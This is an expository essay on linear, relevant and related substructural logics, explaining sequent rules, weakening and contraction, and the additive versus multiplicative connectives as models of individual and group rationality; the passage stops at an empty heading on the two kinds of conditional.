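# Reasoning without weakening: linear and relevant logic as models of individual and collective rationality

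## Entailment, structural rules and the logics compared

Linear logic and relevant logic are weaker than classical logic, the logic of ordinary textbooks. Classical logic allows a reasoner to add unused premises to a valid argument and to use a premise as many times as the argument needs. Relevant logic does not allow the first, and linear logic allows neither. Logicians call these systems, along with several related ones, substructural logics.

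The choice of logic matters to epistemology because philosophers use logics as standards of rational belief, both for individuals and for groups, such as courts and committees, that must reach common verdicts. Judgment aggregation, the theory of how groups combine their members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions, normally uses classical logic as its standard. Its best-known results concern majority votes that produce an inconsistent group verdict even though every voter is consistent. In *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics*, Porello (2017) observed that "inconsistent" here means inconsistent in classical logic, and asked whether the problem remains in weaker logics. Answering that question requires an exact account of entailment between propositions.

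### Sequents and proofs

The German logician Gerhard Gentzen supplied the standard notation in his doctoral thesis, which he published as Gentzen (1935), *Untersuchungen über das logische Schließen I*. A sequent is an expression of the form Γ ⊢ Δ, where Γ and Δ are finite collections of propositions, either of which may be empty. It is the statement that the premises Γ together entail the conclusions Δ, in the sense that if all of Γ holds, at least one member of Δ holds. So a comma on the left works like "and" and a comma on the right works like "or". An example with two conclusions:

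The parcel is at the office or at the depot ⊢ the parcel is at the office, the parcel is at the depot

The same reading applies when one or both sides of a sequent are empty, as the English translation, Gentzen (1969), *Investigations into Logical Deduction*, explains. The sequent ⊢ A means that A holds without premises, and Γ ⊢ means that the formulas in Γ do not all hold, so Γ is inconsistent. A sequent with both sides empty is a falsehood.

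A sequent resembles a conditional, and Γ, A ⊢ B is derivable exactly when Γ ⊢ A → B is. But A → B is itself a proposition, which someone may believe, deny or build into a longer one, whereas A ⊢ B is a claim about two propositions. Gentzen kept the two apart for a technical reason. If he had written every line of a proof as one long conditional, each line would have contained extra occurrences of "and" and "if", and the rules for those words would have been mixed up with the rules for handling premises.

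A proof in a sequent calculus is a tree of sequents. The sequents at the tips have the form A ⊢ A, and each further sequent follows from one or two above it by a rule. The tree proves the sequent at its root. Most of the rules introduce a connective to the left or right of the turnstile (⊢). The negation rules move a proposition across the turnstile: from Γ ⊢ A, Δ we infer Γ, ¬A ⊢ Δ, and from Γ, A ⊢ Δ we infer Γ ⊢ ¬A, Δ. The right-hand rule for "if" (→) lets us infer Γ ⊢ A → B, Δ from Γ, A ⊢ B, Δ. The left-hand rule joins two proofs: from Γ ⊢ A, Δ and Γ′, B ⊢ Δ′ we infer Γ, Γ′, A → B ⊢ Δ, Δ′.

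```
A ⊢ A        B ⊢ B
------------------   (→ on the left)
  A, A → B ⊢ B
------------------   (¬ on the left)
  A, A → B, ¬B ⊢
```

The middle line is modus ponens, the inference from A and "if A then B" to B. The last line means that nobody can consistently accept A and "if A then B" while denying B.

### The structural rules

Modus ponens concerns conditionals and has nothing to offer about a proposition of another form. A structural rule, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substructural Logics*, applies to all propositions alike, whatever their form. It governs how premises and conclusions combine. Gentzen called the rules for connectives "operational" and listed four structural ones. Three of them have a left-hand and a right-hand version:

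| Rule | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | from Γ ⊢ Δ infer Γ, A ⊢ Δ | from Γ ⊢ Δ infer Γ ⊢ Δ, A |
| Contraction | from Γ, A, A ⊢ Δ infer Γ, A ⊢ Δ | from Γ ⊢ Δ, A, A infer Γ ⊢ Δ, A |
| Exchange | from Γ, A, B, Γ′ ⊢ Δ infer Γ, B, A, Γ′ ⊢ Δ | from Γ ⊢ Δ, A, B, Δ′ infer Γ ⊢ Δ, B, A, Δ′ |

The fourth, cut, links the two sides: from Γ ⊢ A, Δ and Γ′, A ⊢ Δ′ infer Γ, Γ′ ⊢ Δ, Δ′.

Weakening, called "thinning" in the English translation of Gentzen, is the rule that an entailment survives the addition of further premises or conclusions. For example, "the shop closes at six" and "it is now seven" together entail "the shop is closed". Left weakening lets us add the premise that the shopkeeper is left-handed, and the argument remains good. Right weakening lets us draw the weaker conclusion that either the shop is closed or it is snowing in Oslo. Weakening also has consequences for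 "if". It takes us from A ⊢ A to A, B ⊢ A, and moving B across the turnstile gives A ⊢ B → A. Anyone who accepts that the shop is closed must then accept that if the moon is made of cheese, the shop is closed. The rule for "if" works normally in this proof, and the unused premise B comes in by weakening.

Contraction is the rule that two copies of a premise may be replaced by one. Suppose that every member receives the newsletter, every member may vote, and Ada is a member. It follows that Ada receives the newsletter and may vote. The argument uses the premise about Ada twice, once for each half of the conclusion. A strict account of the argument therefore lists it twice, and contraction reduces the two entries to one. Nobody would object, since reasoning from a fact does not use it up.

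Contraction and weakening can give wrong results for resources that are used up, such as money. In Porello's example, one euro buys one coffee, E → C. From E and E → C we can derive the coffee, and a second copy of E gives us a euro as well. Contraction then deletes one copy of E, so a single euro yields both the coffee and the euro. Pientka (2025), in *Lecture 5 (Substructural Logic)*, uses a price list on which tea costs one dollar and coffee two. Contraction would let a single dollar pay for the coffee, and weakening would let two dollars buy one tea, with the second dollar unaccounted for. Contraction has also come under suspicion because it is a step in the standard derivations of the liar paradox and Curry's paradox.

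Exchange is the rule that the order of premises does not matter. For example, "It is Monday" and "The museum closes on Mondays" support the same conclusion in either order. Order does matter when the premises are words in a sentence, so the Lambek calculus (Joachim Lambek, 1958), which was designed for linguistics, drops exchange along with weakening and contraction. Porello suggests using it for agendas on which the group accepts propositions in a definite order over time.

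Every use of an intermediate conclusion in a proof relies on the cut rule. For example, the neighbours' car is gone and their lights are off, so they are out; if they are out, nobody will take in the parcel. Cut lets us conclude from the car, the lights and the conditional that nobody will take in the parcel, without listing "they are out" as a premise. Gentzen's main theorem, the *Hauptsatz*, states that in his calculi any proof that uses cut can be replaced by a proof of the same sequent without it. The cut-free proof, which Gentzen says "is not roundabout", contains only propositions from the final line or parts of them.

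The theorem can be used to show that something has *no* proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) notes that cut is dispensable in linear logic too. Suppose that linear logic, which lacks weakening, had a proof of p, q ⊢ p, where p and q are unrelated simple propositions. Then it would also have a proof without cut. Every other rule puts a connective or a logical constant into its bottom line, and p, q ⊢ p contains neither. The proof would therefore have to be a single starting line of the form A ⊢ A, but p, q ⊢ p does not have that form. So linear logic does not contain the inference from p and q to p when only the comma joins the premises.

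### Sets and multisets

Classical logic can treat a person's beliefs as a set, with no order or repetitions, because of its structural rules. Exchange allows premises to be reordered. Contraction reduces two copies of a premise to one, and weakening allows a second copy to be added, since it allows any further premise. With both contraction and weakening, A, A ⊢ Δ is derivable exactly when A ⊢ Δ is, so the number of copies does not matter.

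Linear logic has neither weakening nor contraction, so its premises form a multiset, a collection in which the number of copies matters but the order does not. For example, if a premise represents one euro, two copies of it represent two euros.

Relevant logic also treats premises as a multiset, though it keeps contraction. Contraction only removes copies, so it does not let us derive p, p ⊢ p from p ⊢ p. Treating the premises as a set would allow this step, which tacitly readmits a little weakening.

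### The logics

Classical logic has all the structural rules and any number of conclusions on the right. Gentzen named his calculus for it LK, the K from the German *klassisch*. In it the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", has a short proof, which uses the rule that a disjunction follows from either of its parts:

```
A ⊢ A
⊢ A, ¬A               (¬ on the right)
⊢ A, A ∨ ¬A           (∨ on the right)
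⊢ A ∨ ¬A, A ∨ ¬A      (∨ on the right)
⊢ A ∨ ¬A              (contraction)
```

Intuitionistic logic is the logic of constructive proof, in which proving "A or B" requires proving A or proving B. Gentzen obtained it from LK with a single restriction, that no sequent may have more than one formula on the right. Under this restriction, the proof above stops at its second line. Weakening and contraction still apply on the left. On the right, contraction can never apply, and weakening can only add a formula when the right side is empty. Weakening therefore still takes A, ¬A ⊢ to A, ¬A ⊢ B, so a contradiction entails everything, as in classical logic.

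Relevant logic began from dissatisfaction with inferences like A ⊢ B → A, in which the premise and conclusion may be unrelated. The encyclopedia article *Relevance (Relevant) Logics* traces early axiom systems to Ivan Orlov (1928), Alonzo Church (1951) and Wilhelm Ackermann (1956), and credits Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, working in Pittsburgh in the 1960s and 1970s, with developing relevant logic into a field. Relevant logic keeps the structural rule of contraction and drops weakening. The standard system, R, also contains a law distributing "and" over "or" that a plain sequent calculus cannot prove without weakening.

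The French logician Jean-Yves Girard developed linear logic from the mathematics of proofs and computation. Girard (1987) argued that intuitionistic logic is constructive because its proofs cannot use contraction on the right-hand side. He forbade both contraction and weakening on both sides and again allowed any number of conclusions, which restores the symmetry of the classical calculus. He remarked that logicians could have had the idea fifty years earlier. The full system also has two markers, ! and ?, that readmit weakening and contraction for the propositions that carry them, which let Girard translate intuitionistic logic into it without loss. Porello's work on groups leaves the markers out.

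Affine logic, which the Stanford encyclopedia credits to Grishin, has weakening without contraction, so a reasoner may leave premises unused but may not use any premise more than once.

| Logic | Weakening | Contraction | Conclusions on the right | Premises form a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | yes | yes | any number | set |
| Intuitionistic | yes | yes, on the left | at most one | set |
| Affine | yes | no | any number | multiset |
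| Relevant | no | yes | any number | multiset |
| Linear | no | no | any number | multiset |

All five logics keep exchange, cut and the axiom A ⊢ A. Adding a rule can create new proofs but never removes existing ones, so among the four logics that allow multiple conclusions, linear logic is the weakest and classical logic the strongest. Affine and relevant logic lie between them, and neither contains the other.

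Intuitionistic logic does not fit on that scale. It proves A ⊢ B → A, which linear logic does not, but it fails to prove ¬¬A ⊢ A, which linear logic does. The linear proof starts from A ⊢ A, moves the A on the left to the right as ¬A to get ⊢ A, ¬A, and then moves ¬A to the left as ¬¬A. Intuitionistic logic does not allow the intermediate line, because it has two conclusions, and has no other proof of ¬¬A ⊢ A.

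Without weakening and contraction, "and", "or" and "if" each split into two connectives, which the table does not show. The conditional in the proofs above is one of the two kinds of "if". Its left-hand rule combines two separate collections of premises.

### Consistency and commitment

A collection J of propositions is consistent in a logic when the sequent J ⊢, with nothing on the right, is not derivable in that logic. Porello writes this as J ⊬ ∅. Any pair A, ¬A is inconsistent in all five logics, since the negation rule alone turns A ⊢ A into A, ¬A ⊢. The trio A, A → B, ¬B is also inconsistent in all five, since the proof given earlier used no structural rule.

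Many textbooks instead define an inconsistent set as one that entails everything. In classical logic the two definitions agree, but the proof uses structural rules. If Γ ⊢ is derivable, right weakening gives Γ ⊢ B for every B. Conversely, if Γ entails everything, it entails both B and ¬B for some B; two cuts against B, ¬B ⊢ give Γ, Γ ⊢, and contraction gives Γ ⊢. Without weakening, an inconsistent set need not entail everything. In linear logic, for example, p, ¬p ⊢ is derivable but p, ¬p ⊢ q is not. A person with contradictory beliefs is then still inconsistent, but is not thereby committed to every proposition.

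A logic used as a model of rationality determines which beliefs a person or group may hold together (the consistent ones) and what those beliefs commit them to (whatever follows by the rules of that logic). In all five logics, anyone who accepts A and A → B is committed to B, but accepting A alone commits them to B → A only in the logics with weakening.

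## What giving up weakening and contraction means for a believer

### Beliefs that go unused

Ann believes p, that her parcel has arrived, and then learns q, that the neighbours have bought a piano. She can keep her belief about the parcel, even though p ⊢ p is derivable in linear and relevant logic and p, q ⊢ p is not. In a logic without weakening, Γ ⊢ A means that A follows by an argument that uses everything in Γ, and no argument for the arrival of the parcel uses the piano. Ann's original argument, p ⊢ p, is still valid, and she has gained no reason to doubt p, because p, q ⊢ ¬p is not derivable either.

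The odd result comes from testing all of Ann's beliefs at once. If she were committed only to what her beliefs entail when taken all together, then believing just p and q would commit her to neither. A more sensible definition commits her to whatever *some part* of her beliefs entails. Her commitments then never shrink when she adds a belief, since every part of her old beliefs is still part of the new ones. This definition in effect restores weakening for the believer, though not for her arguments. It still commits her to less than classical logic would, since no part of the pair p, ¬p entails an unrelated q.

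Porello points out that in linear logic A and ¬A are inconsistent, but adding an unrelated C makes the collection consistent, because the contradiction does not use C. A person with contradictory beliefs could then become consistent by learning an unrelated fact, such as the height of a mountain. Porello therefore requires beliefs to be *robustly consistent*, which means consistent as a whole and in every part. In a logic with weakening, the extra requirement changes nothing, because any collection with an inconsistent part is itself inconsistent.

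### The contrast with default reasoning

New information sometimes defeats a conclusion. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that she flies, since birds usually fly. If we then hear that she is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) surveys logics for it. These logics give up monotony, the principle that weakening states as a rule. Porello calls linear logic non-monotonic too, but its failure of monotony has little in common with theirs.

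The inference about Tweety is risky from the start, because its premises can be true and its conclusion false, as they are if she is a penguin. Linear logic has no such inferences. Everything derivable in it is also valid in classical logic, so no further fact could make the premises of a derivable argument true and its conclusion false.

We can see the difference by formalizing the Tweety example in linear logic. Write b for "Tweety is a bird", f for "Tweety flies" and ⊸ for the linear conditional, which obeys the rules given earlier for →. Then b, b ⊸ f ⊢ f. If we add the premises that Tweety is a penguin and that if she is a penguin she does not fly, f does not follow from all four premises. But f would also fail to follow if we had added only that Tweety is yellow. In both cases f still follows from the original two premises, which the reasoner still believes. In the penguin case, the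 reasoner therefore has one argument that Tweety flies and another that she does not, and linear logic gives no reason to prefer either. Default logics often do, under what the encyclopedia article calls the Specificity Principle, by which an inference from a narrower description, such as "penguin", overrides a conflicting inference from a broader one, such as "bird".

In another respect, default logics stay closer to classical logic than linear logic does. Logicians commonly treat two principles as central to default logics. Reflexivity is the principle that every premise is also a conclusion, so p follows from p and q. Cautious monotony is the principle that we lose no conclusions by adding a premise that already followed from the others. Linear logic satisfies neither. For example, p & q, where & is the additive "and", entails either of its parts, so p & q ⊢ p and p & q ⊢ q are both derivable.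 But p & q, q ⊢ p is not, because the extra q would go unused.

Whether a believer should want to drop weakening depends on what she is asking. French and Ripley (2014), in *Contractions of noncontractive consequence relations*, distinguish the question "is this enough?" from the question "is this exactly what's needed?". People who gather information to see what it shows are normally asking whether it is enough, and for them weakening is harmless. The stricter question matters to someone who wants to know what a conclusion rests on. Suppose she concludes that a shop will be closed at seven because it closes at six, and then finds it open. One of the premises she used must be wrong, but she has no reason to doubt an unused premise, such as that the shopkeeper is left-handed. But these logics track which premises an argument uses, and it may use some it doesn't need. For example, p, p ⊸ p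 ⊢ p is derivable in linear logic, although p alone is enough.

### Counting premises

The full proof behind Porello's example of the euro and the coffee uses ⊗, the multiplicative "and", which means having both things together. The right-hand rule for ⊗ joins two proofs and adds up their premises.

```
E ⊢ E        C ⊢ C
-------------------   (⊸ on the left)
   E, E ⊸ C ⊢ C               E ⊢ E
   ---------------------------------   (⊗ on the right)
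         E, E, E ⊸ C ⊢ C ⊗ E
   ---------------------------------   (contraction)
          E, E ⊸ C ⊢ C ⊗ E
```

The third line is true of any café, because with two euros and the offer of a coffee for a euro, we can end up with a coffee and a euro. The last line is false, and linear logic doesn't allow the step that leads to it.

The offer E ⊸ C is also a premise, so a purchase uses it up, like a voucher. Buying two coffees therefore takes two euros and two copies of the offer. Porello avoids this by treating the price as an axiom, which a proof can use any number of times. For agendas about trade, Porello instead suggests listing as many copies of a deal as the traders may want to make.

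The same counting applies to ordinary beliefs. The glossary entry *Contraction* in The Logic Notes, an online logic text, contains a proof that "p, and if p then q" entails q. Suppose Ben has the single belief "today is a holiday, and if today is a holiday the bank is shut". To conclude that the bank is shut, he takes out each half and applies one to the other, which means using the belief twice. With & for "and", what he has proved is

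(p ⊸ q) & p, (p ⊸ q) & p ⊢ q

and only contraction reduces the two copies to one. Most people would take this last step without noticing it. Relevant logic keeps contraction and so lets Ben draw the conclusion from a single copy, while linear logic does not.

A contradiction behaves still more strangely. ALL, the additive fragment of linear logic, has &, the additive "or" (⊕) and negation. In ALL, two copies of A & ¬A are inconsistent:

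```
A ⊢ A
A & ¬A ⊢ A             (& on the left)
A & ¬A, ¬A ⊢           (¬ on the left)
A & ¬A, A & ¬A ⊢       (& on the left)
```

A single copy of A & ¬A is consistent in ALL, because the sequent A & ¬A ⊢ contains only one proposition, and every derivable sequent contains exactly two as long as the language has no constants for "true" and "false". Porello takes this property from Hughes and van Glabbeek. It holds because the starting lines A ⊢ A contain two propositions and every rule preserves that number. The negation rules only move a proposition across the turnstile. The rules for & and ⊕ replace a proposition with a compound that contains it, and where they join two proofs, the other proposition must be the same in both and appears only once in the result. Cut starts from two sequents with two propositions each and removes two of the four.

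This is because a single copy of A & ¬A yields either A or ¬A, whichever we choose, but a contradiction needs both. Someone who holds A and ¬A as two separate beliefs is inconsistent in the ordinary way. Contraction would turn the last line of the proof into A & ¬A ⊢, so even one copy is inconsistent in classical, intuitionistic and relevant logic, which all allow contraction. It is hard to see how the difference between one copy and two could apply to a real person. People don't seem to believe a contradiction a particular number of times, at least until we say what a copy of a premise is.

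### Three readings of a premise

Logicians and philosophers have interpreted premises in these logics as resources, steps in an argument, or pieces of evidence. The interpretation determines what it means to add a premise or to repeat one.

| Reading | Why p, q ⊢ p fails | What two copies of A are |
|---|---|---|
| Resources spent | q is left over | twice as much of A |
| Premises used | the argument does not use q | two uses of A in one argument |
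| Pieces of evidence | the evidence for q does not support p | two separate bodies of evidence for A |

The resource reading, which treats premises like money, supports dropping both rules. Contraction would let a euro appear from nowhere and weakening would let one vanish, so neither is acceptable if the accounts must balance. Someone who may throw euros away can keep weakening, which gives affine logic. On this reading modus ponens consumes its premises, so that, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on linear logic, A ⇒ B and A "are no longer available" once we have combined them to get B.

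Beliefs are not used up when we reason from them. Ben still believes that today is a holiday after he has concluded that the bank is shut. Dutilh Novaes (2012), in *Still worrying about revisionary approaches to logic*, says the same of arguments between people, where a premise that the parties have accepted is available to all of them and does not "wear out". French and Ripley state the objection at length, though they do not endorse it. Premises that we know do not become unknown when we appeal to them, and if we are only supposing something, we are free to suppose it again. Repetition makes no difference in conclusions either, since narrowing the possibilities down to "A or A" is the same as narrowing them down to A. Dutilh Novaes also argues from truth. The situations in which A, A and B are all true are exactly those in which A and B are true, so if a valid argument is one that necessarily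 preserves truth, contraction cannot fail.

The computer scientist Philip Wadler, whom Accattoli quotes in *Introduction to Linear Logic*, says that traditional logic is about truth, which is free, and linear logic is about food, which has a cost. *Logic of Dynamics & Dynamics of Logic* (Coecke, Moore and Smets 2001) traces a similar contrast, between actions and stable truths, to Girard, and describes classical formulas as unlimited or eternal resources. On this view, beliefs are resources that never run out, so a logic that counts them has no advantage over one that does not.

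French and Ripley find a further weakness in the comparison of premises with money. Enough of one currency will buy any other, but no number of copies of p will yield an unrelated q, so the kind of premise matters as well as the amount.

### What a believer might be counting

The objection does not apply if we read premises as used but not spent, because an argument can then use a belief twice, or not at all, without the believer losing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on substructural logics gives relevance as the motive for relevant logics. Relevance is a good reason to drop weakening, because a list of premises that includes unused ones is wrong about what the conclusion rests on. It is not a reason to drop contraction. The number of times an argument appeals to Ada's membership is a fact about the argument, and anyone who believes that she is a member can appeal to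 it as often as they like. This reading therefore leads to relevant logic. The stricter rule that Pientka gives for linear logic, that we must use each assumption exactly as many times as it appears, needs further justification.

French and Ripley offer a compromise to defenders of that stricter rule, who could count copies of each proposition while working out a proof and ignore the count when reporting the result. For purposes of argument, Γ then entails Δ if some number of copies of the propositions in Γ entails some number of copies of those in Δ. They work this out for affine logic with a truth predicate. In that logic, deriving (p & q) ⊕ (p & r) takes two copies of p & (q ⊕ r), so the entailment holds once we ignore the count. But p still doesn't entail q, because no number of copies of p entails q.

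The compromise causes a problem when conclusions become premises. Let D be p ⊕ ¬p, the additive form of "p or not p". The sequent ⊢ D, D is derivable, so D counts as established. The sequent D, D ⊢ D ⊗ D is also derivable, so D counts as entailing D ⊗ D. Yet French and Ripley prove that no number of copies of D ⊗ D is derivable without premises. Cut therefore fails, and we cannot always reason from a conclusion we have established. That is a serious limitation for a believer, because most of what anyone believes comes from earlier conclusions.

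The evidence reading gives a better reason for counting copies of a premise. Goertzel (2020), in *Uncertain Linear Logic via Fibring of Probabilistic and Fuzzy Logic*, ties each proposition to the set of observations that support it. When we infer B from A, the observations behind A become the support for B. If we then use A and B as though each had its own support, we count the same observations twice. Suppose a nurse reads 39 degrees on a thermometer, concludes that a child has a fever, and concludes from the fever that the child has an infection. If she treats the fever and the infection as two independent reasons to call a doctor, she counts one reading twice. Several people can easily make the same mistake when they pool reports that all go back to one source. On this reading, two copies of a premise represent two independent pieces of evidence, and contraction would let us use one piece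 as if it were two.

Goertzel's numerical example shows how much the overlap between samples matters. Out of a population of 100, someone checks 20 people and finds that half are American, and checks 10 people and finds that three are "crazy". If the two samples were independent, the probability that a person is both is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the samples overlapped as much as possible and all three crazy people were among the Americans, it is 0.3. Goertzel identifies the multiplicative "and" with the calculation for independent evidence and the additive "and" with the calculation for shared evidence.

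A ban on contraction is harmless when we use the additive "and" to join conclusions that rest on the same premise. Suppose we are 90 per cent sure that Ada is a member, and certain that members receive the newsletter and may vote. We should then be at least 90 per cent sure that she receives the newsletter and may vote. Multiplying would give 81 per cent, which is too low because both conclusions rest on the same fact about Ada. Goertzel's additive "and" takes the smaller of the two figures, which gives 90 per cent. In linear logic, one copy of the premise about Ada is enough for the additive conclusion, provided we treat the two rules about members as axioms. The multiplicative conclusion needs a second copy because it requires separate support for each fact.

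Probability theory does not support Goertzel's claim that the limits on weakening also guard against double-counting. If an entailment only required the conclusion's probability to be at least the product of the premises' probabilities, weakening would be safe, because an extra premise can never raise that product. Contraction would fail, because using a premise of probability 0.5 twice gives a product of 0.25, and a conclusion that meets that threshold may still be less probable than 0.5.

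*Substructural Epistemic Logics* (Sedlár 2015) gives a better reason for dropping weakening on the evidence reading. Alice hears rain beating on her window while the radio forecasts sunny weather. Her evidence warrants both the belief that it is raining and the belief that it is not, but no belief about whether a canal surrounds the centre of Groningen. With weakening on the right, the contradiction about the rain would entail both that there is such a canal and that there is not. Sedlár models what Alice's evidence warrants with a substructural logic, and her implicit beliefs with ordinary modal logic, which is built on classical logic. Goertzel's double-counting and Alice's conflicting evidence together support dropping both rules, but only for evidence that may mislead. Goertzel uses the marker ! to allow both rules again for propositions for which we have unlimited evidence.

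A defender of counting can also appeal to the reasoner's limits. Sedlár's example is Beth, a student who has just learned a complete set of axioms for first-order logic. Some complicated theorem follows from them, but she has never proved it, so her evidence does not support it. Standard epistemic logic implies that she believes it anyway, which is the problem of logical omniscience. Counting partly solves this problem if the number of copies of an axiom is the number of times Beth can manage to appeal to it. If she has ten copies, she cannot reach a theorem whose proof needs twelve appeals, whereas with contraction one copy would be enough. This argument does not support dropping weakening, since a reasoner with limited resources can still leave a premise unused, so it leads to affine logic rather than linear logic.

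A logic without contraction limits how often Beth appeals to her axioms, but not how long she has to think. A proof can use each premise once and still be very long, because the rules for the connectives may take many steps. Similarly, in Sedlár's models, a body of evidence that warrants a proposition also warrants everything that proposition entails in the substructural logic, however hard the entailment is to find.

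## Additive and multiplicative connectives

Linear logic has two symbols for "and". The proof about the euro and the coffee used ⊗, and the proof about the contradiction in ALL used &. Classical logic needs only one, although textbooks give it different rules. Some allow "A and B" only when the same premises yield both parts. Others combine separate arguments for A and B and list the premises of both. Curien (2018), in *Introduction to linear logic and ludics, Part I*, notes that logicians ignored the difference because the two sets of rules are equivalent given weakening and contraction. Without these, the two sets define different connectives. Girard called the first set additive and the second multiplicative, and relevant logicians call them extensional and intensional. "Or" and "if" split in the same way.

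### The rules

In the table, Γ, Γ′, Δ and Δ′ stand for any multisets of propositions. Logicians pronounce & as "with", ⊗ as "tensor", ⊕ as "plus" and ⅋ as "par".

| | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| & | from Γ, A ⊢ Δ, or from Γ, B ⊢ Δ, infer Γ, A & B ⊢ Δ | from Γ ⊢ A, Δ and Γ ⊢ B, Δ infer Γ ⊢ A & B, Δ |
| ⊗ | from Γ, A, B ⊢ Δ infer Γ, A ⊗ B ⊢ Δ | from Γ ⊢ A, Δ and Γ′ ⊢ B, Δ′ infer Γ, Γ′ ⊢ A ⊗ B, Δ, Δ′ |
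| ⊕ | from Γ, A ⊢ Δ and Γ, B ⊢ Δ infer Γ, A ⊕ B ⊢ Δ | from Γ ⊢ A, Δ, or from Γ ⊢ B, Δ, infer Γ ⊢ A ⊕ B, Δ |
| ⅋ | from Γ, A ⊢ Δ and Γ′, B ⊢ Δ′ infer Γ, Γ′, A ⅋ B ⊢ Δ, Δ′ | from Γ ⊢ A, B, Δ infer Γ ⊢ A ⅋ B, Δ |
| ⊸ | from Γ ⊢ A, Δ and Γ′, B ⊢ Δ′ infer Γ, Γ′, A ⊸ B ⊢ Δ, Δ′ | from Γ, A ⊢ B, Δ infer Γ ⊢ A ⊸ B, Δ |

If an additive rule starts from two sequents, both must have exactly the same Γ and Δ, and the result lists them once. If a multiplicative rule starts from two sequents, their premises may differ, and the result lists all of them. The left-hand rules for "and" give us one part of A & B, whichever we choose, but both parts of A ⊗ B, and without weakening we have to use both.

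The left-hand rule for ⊗ only replaces a comma with ⊗, so a comma between premises means ⊗. Similarly, a comma between conclusions means ⅋. Someone who believes A and ¬A separately is therefore inconsistent for the same reason that the single proposition A ⊗ ¬A is. Negation turns each "and" into the "or" of the same family, so ¬(A & B) is equivalent to ¬A ⊕ ¬B, and ¬(A ⊗ B) is equivalent to ¬A ⅋ ¬B.

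The names "additive" and "multiplicative" have some basis in arithmetic. ⊗ distributes over ⊕ as multiplication distributes over addition, so A ⊗ (B ⊕ C) is equivalent to (A ⊗ B) ⊕ (A ⊗ C). Curien also describes a model that represents each proposition as a set of points. If the sets for A and B have m and n points, the set for A ⊗ B has mn points and the set for A & B has m + n. Paoli (2005), in *The Ambiguity of Quantifiers*, still finds the word "additive" misleading, because A & A is equivalent to A, while adding a number to itself normally changes it.

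### Shared and separate premises

As before, Ada belongs to a club whose members may vote and receive the newsletter. Suppose that the club also lets pensioners pay half the fee, and treat all these rules as axioms. Here are two arguments about Ada:

- Ada is a member, so she may vote. Ada is a member, so she receives the newsletter.
- Ada is a member, so she may vote. Ada is a pensioner, so she pays half the fee.

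Both halves of the first argument rest on the same premise. Writing M for "Ada is a member", V for "she may vote" and N for "she receives the newsletter", we have M ⊢ V and M ⊢ N, so the right-hand rule for & gives M ⊢ V & N. The halves of the second argument rest on different premises. Writing P for "Ada is a pensioner" and H for "she pays half the fee", we have M ⊢ V and P ⊢ H. The rule for & does not apply because M and P differ, but the rule for ⊗ gives M, P ⊢ V ⊗ H.

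We cannot use & in the second argument even by deriving both conclusions from M and P together. That would require M, P ⊢ V, in which her pension is not used.

Curien illustrates the two conjunctions with Yves Lafont's example of a 17-euro menu with several courses. Here ⊗ joins the courses, because the customer gets all of them, and & joins the options within a course, because the customer picks one. If the kitchen chose instead, as with a soup of the day, the connective would be ⊕. Porello (2013), in *A Proof-Theoretical View of Collective Rationality*, applies the two conjunctions to voting, using & where a single coalition of voters accepts both parts of a conjunction and ⊗ where different coalitions may accept them.

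### How weakening and contraction merge the two conjunctions

With weakening, A ⊗ B entails A & B:

```
A ⊢ A                       B ⊢ B
--------- (weakening)       --------- (weakening)
A, B ⊢ A                    A, B ⊢ B
------------------------------------- (& on the right)
            A, B ⊢ A & B
           --------------  (⊗ on the left)
           A ⊗ B ⊢ A & B
```

The proof starts from the axioms A ⊢ A and B ⊢ B. Weakening adds B to the premises of the first and A to the premises of the second, so both sequents have the premises A, B. The right-hand rule for & then joins them, and the left-hand rule for ⊗ turns the comma into ⊗, which gives A ⊗ B ⊢ A & B.

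Without weakening, the proof of p ⊗ q ⊢ p & q fails because the rule for & cannot join the axioms p ⊢ p and q ⊢ q, whose premises differ. If p and q are distinct atomic propositions, no other proof works either. A cut-free proof has to break up both compounds, and in either order this requires a proof of p, q ⊢ p, which linear logic does not have.

With contraction, A & B entails A ⊗ B:

```
A ⊢ A                         B ⊢ B
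---------- (& on the left)    ---------- (& on the left)
A & B ⊢ A                     A & B ⊢ B
----------------------------------------- (⊗ on the right)
          A & B, A & B ⊢ A ⊗ B
          --------------------  (contraction)
             A & B ⊢ A ⊗ B
```

The left rule for & derives A from one copy of A & B and B from another. The right rule for ⊗ combines these into a derivation of A ⊗ B from both copies, and contraction reduces the two copies to one.

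Without contraction, we can still prove the second-to-last line, which has two copies of A & B, but we cannot reduce them to one. Suppose there were a cut-free proof of p & q ⊢ p ⊗ q. The right-hand rule for ⊗ divides the premises between p and q. Since there is only one premise, we would have to prove either p or q from no premises, which is impossible for a simple proposition.

The multiplicative conjunction A ⊗ B entails the additive conjunction A & B by weakening, and A & B entails A ⊗ B by contraction. Affine logic has weakening but not contraction, so only the first entailment holds. Relevant logic has contraction but not weakening, so only the second holds. Linear logic has neither rule, so neither entailment holds. Classical logic has both, so the two conjunctions are equivalent.

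### Two kinds of "or"

The disjunctions behave in the same way, except that the structural rules apply on the right. Weakening turns A ⊢ A into A ⊢ A, B and also turns B ⊢ B into B ⊢ A, B. The left-hand rule for ⊕ joins these into A ⊕ B ⊢ A, B, and the right-hand rule for ⅋ gives A ⊕ B ⊢ A ⅋ B. For the converse, we start from A ⊢ A ⊕ B and B ⊢ A ⊕ B. The left-hand rule for ⅋ joins them into A ⅋ B ⊢ A ⊕ B, A ⊕ B, and contraction on the right removes the extra copy. Without weakening, the first derivation cannot introduce the missing conclusions, and without contraction, the second ends with two copies of A ⊕ B.

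The right-hand rule for A ⊕ B requires a derivation of one of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ⊕ has the disjunction property, which constructive logicians require of "or". This means that if A ⊕ B is provable without premises, then A is provable or B is. The other disjunction, A ⅋ B, requires only a connection between its parts. It is equivalent to ¬A ⊸ B ("if not A, then B") and to ¬B ⊸ A.

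The law of excluded middle therefore has two versions. The multiplicative version, A ⅋ ¬A, follows from ⊢ A, ¬A by the rule for ⅋. It is equivalent to A ⊸ A, which intuitionists also accept. The additive version, A ⊕ ¬A, is not provable in linear logic. The proof of excluded middle in Gentzen's LK uses the rules for ⊕, so it needs contraction in its last step.

### Two kinds of "if"

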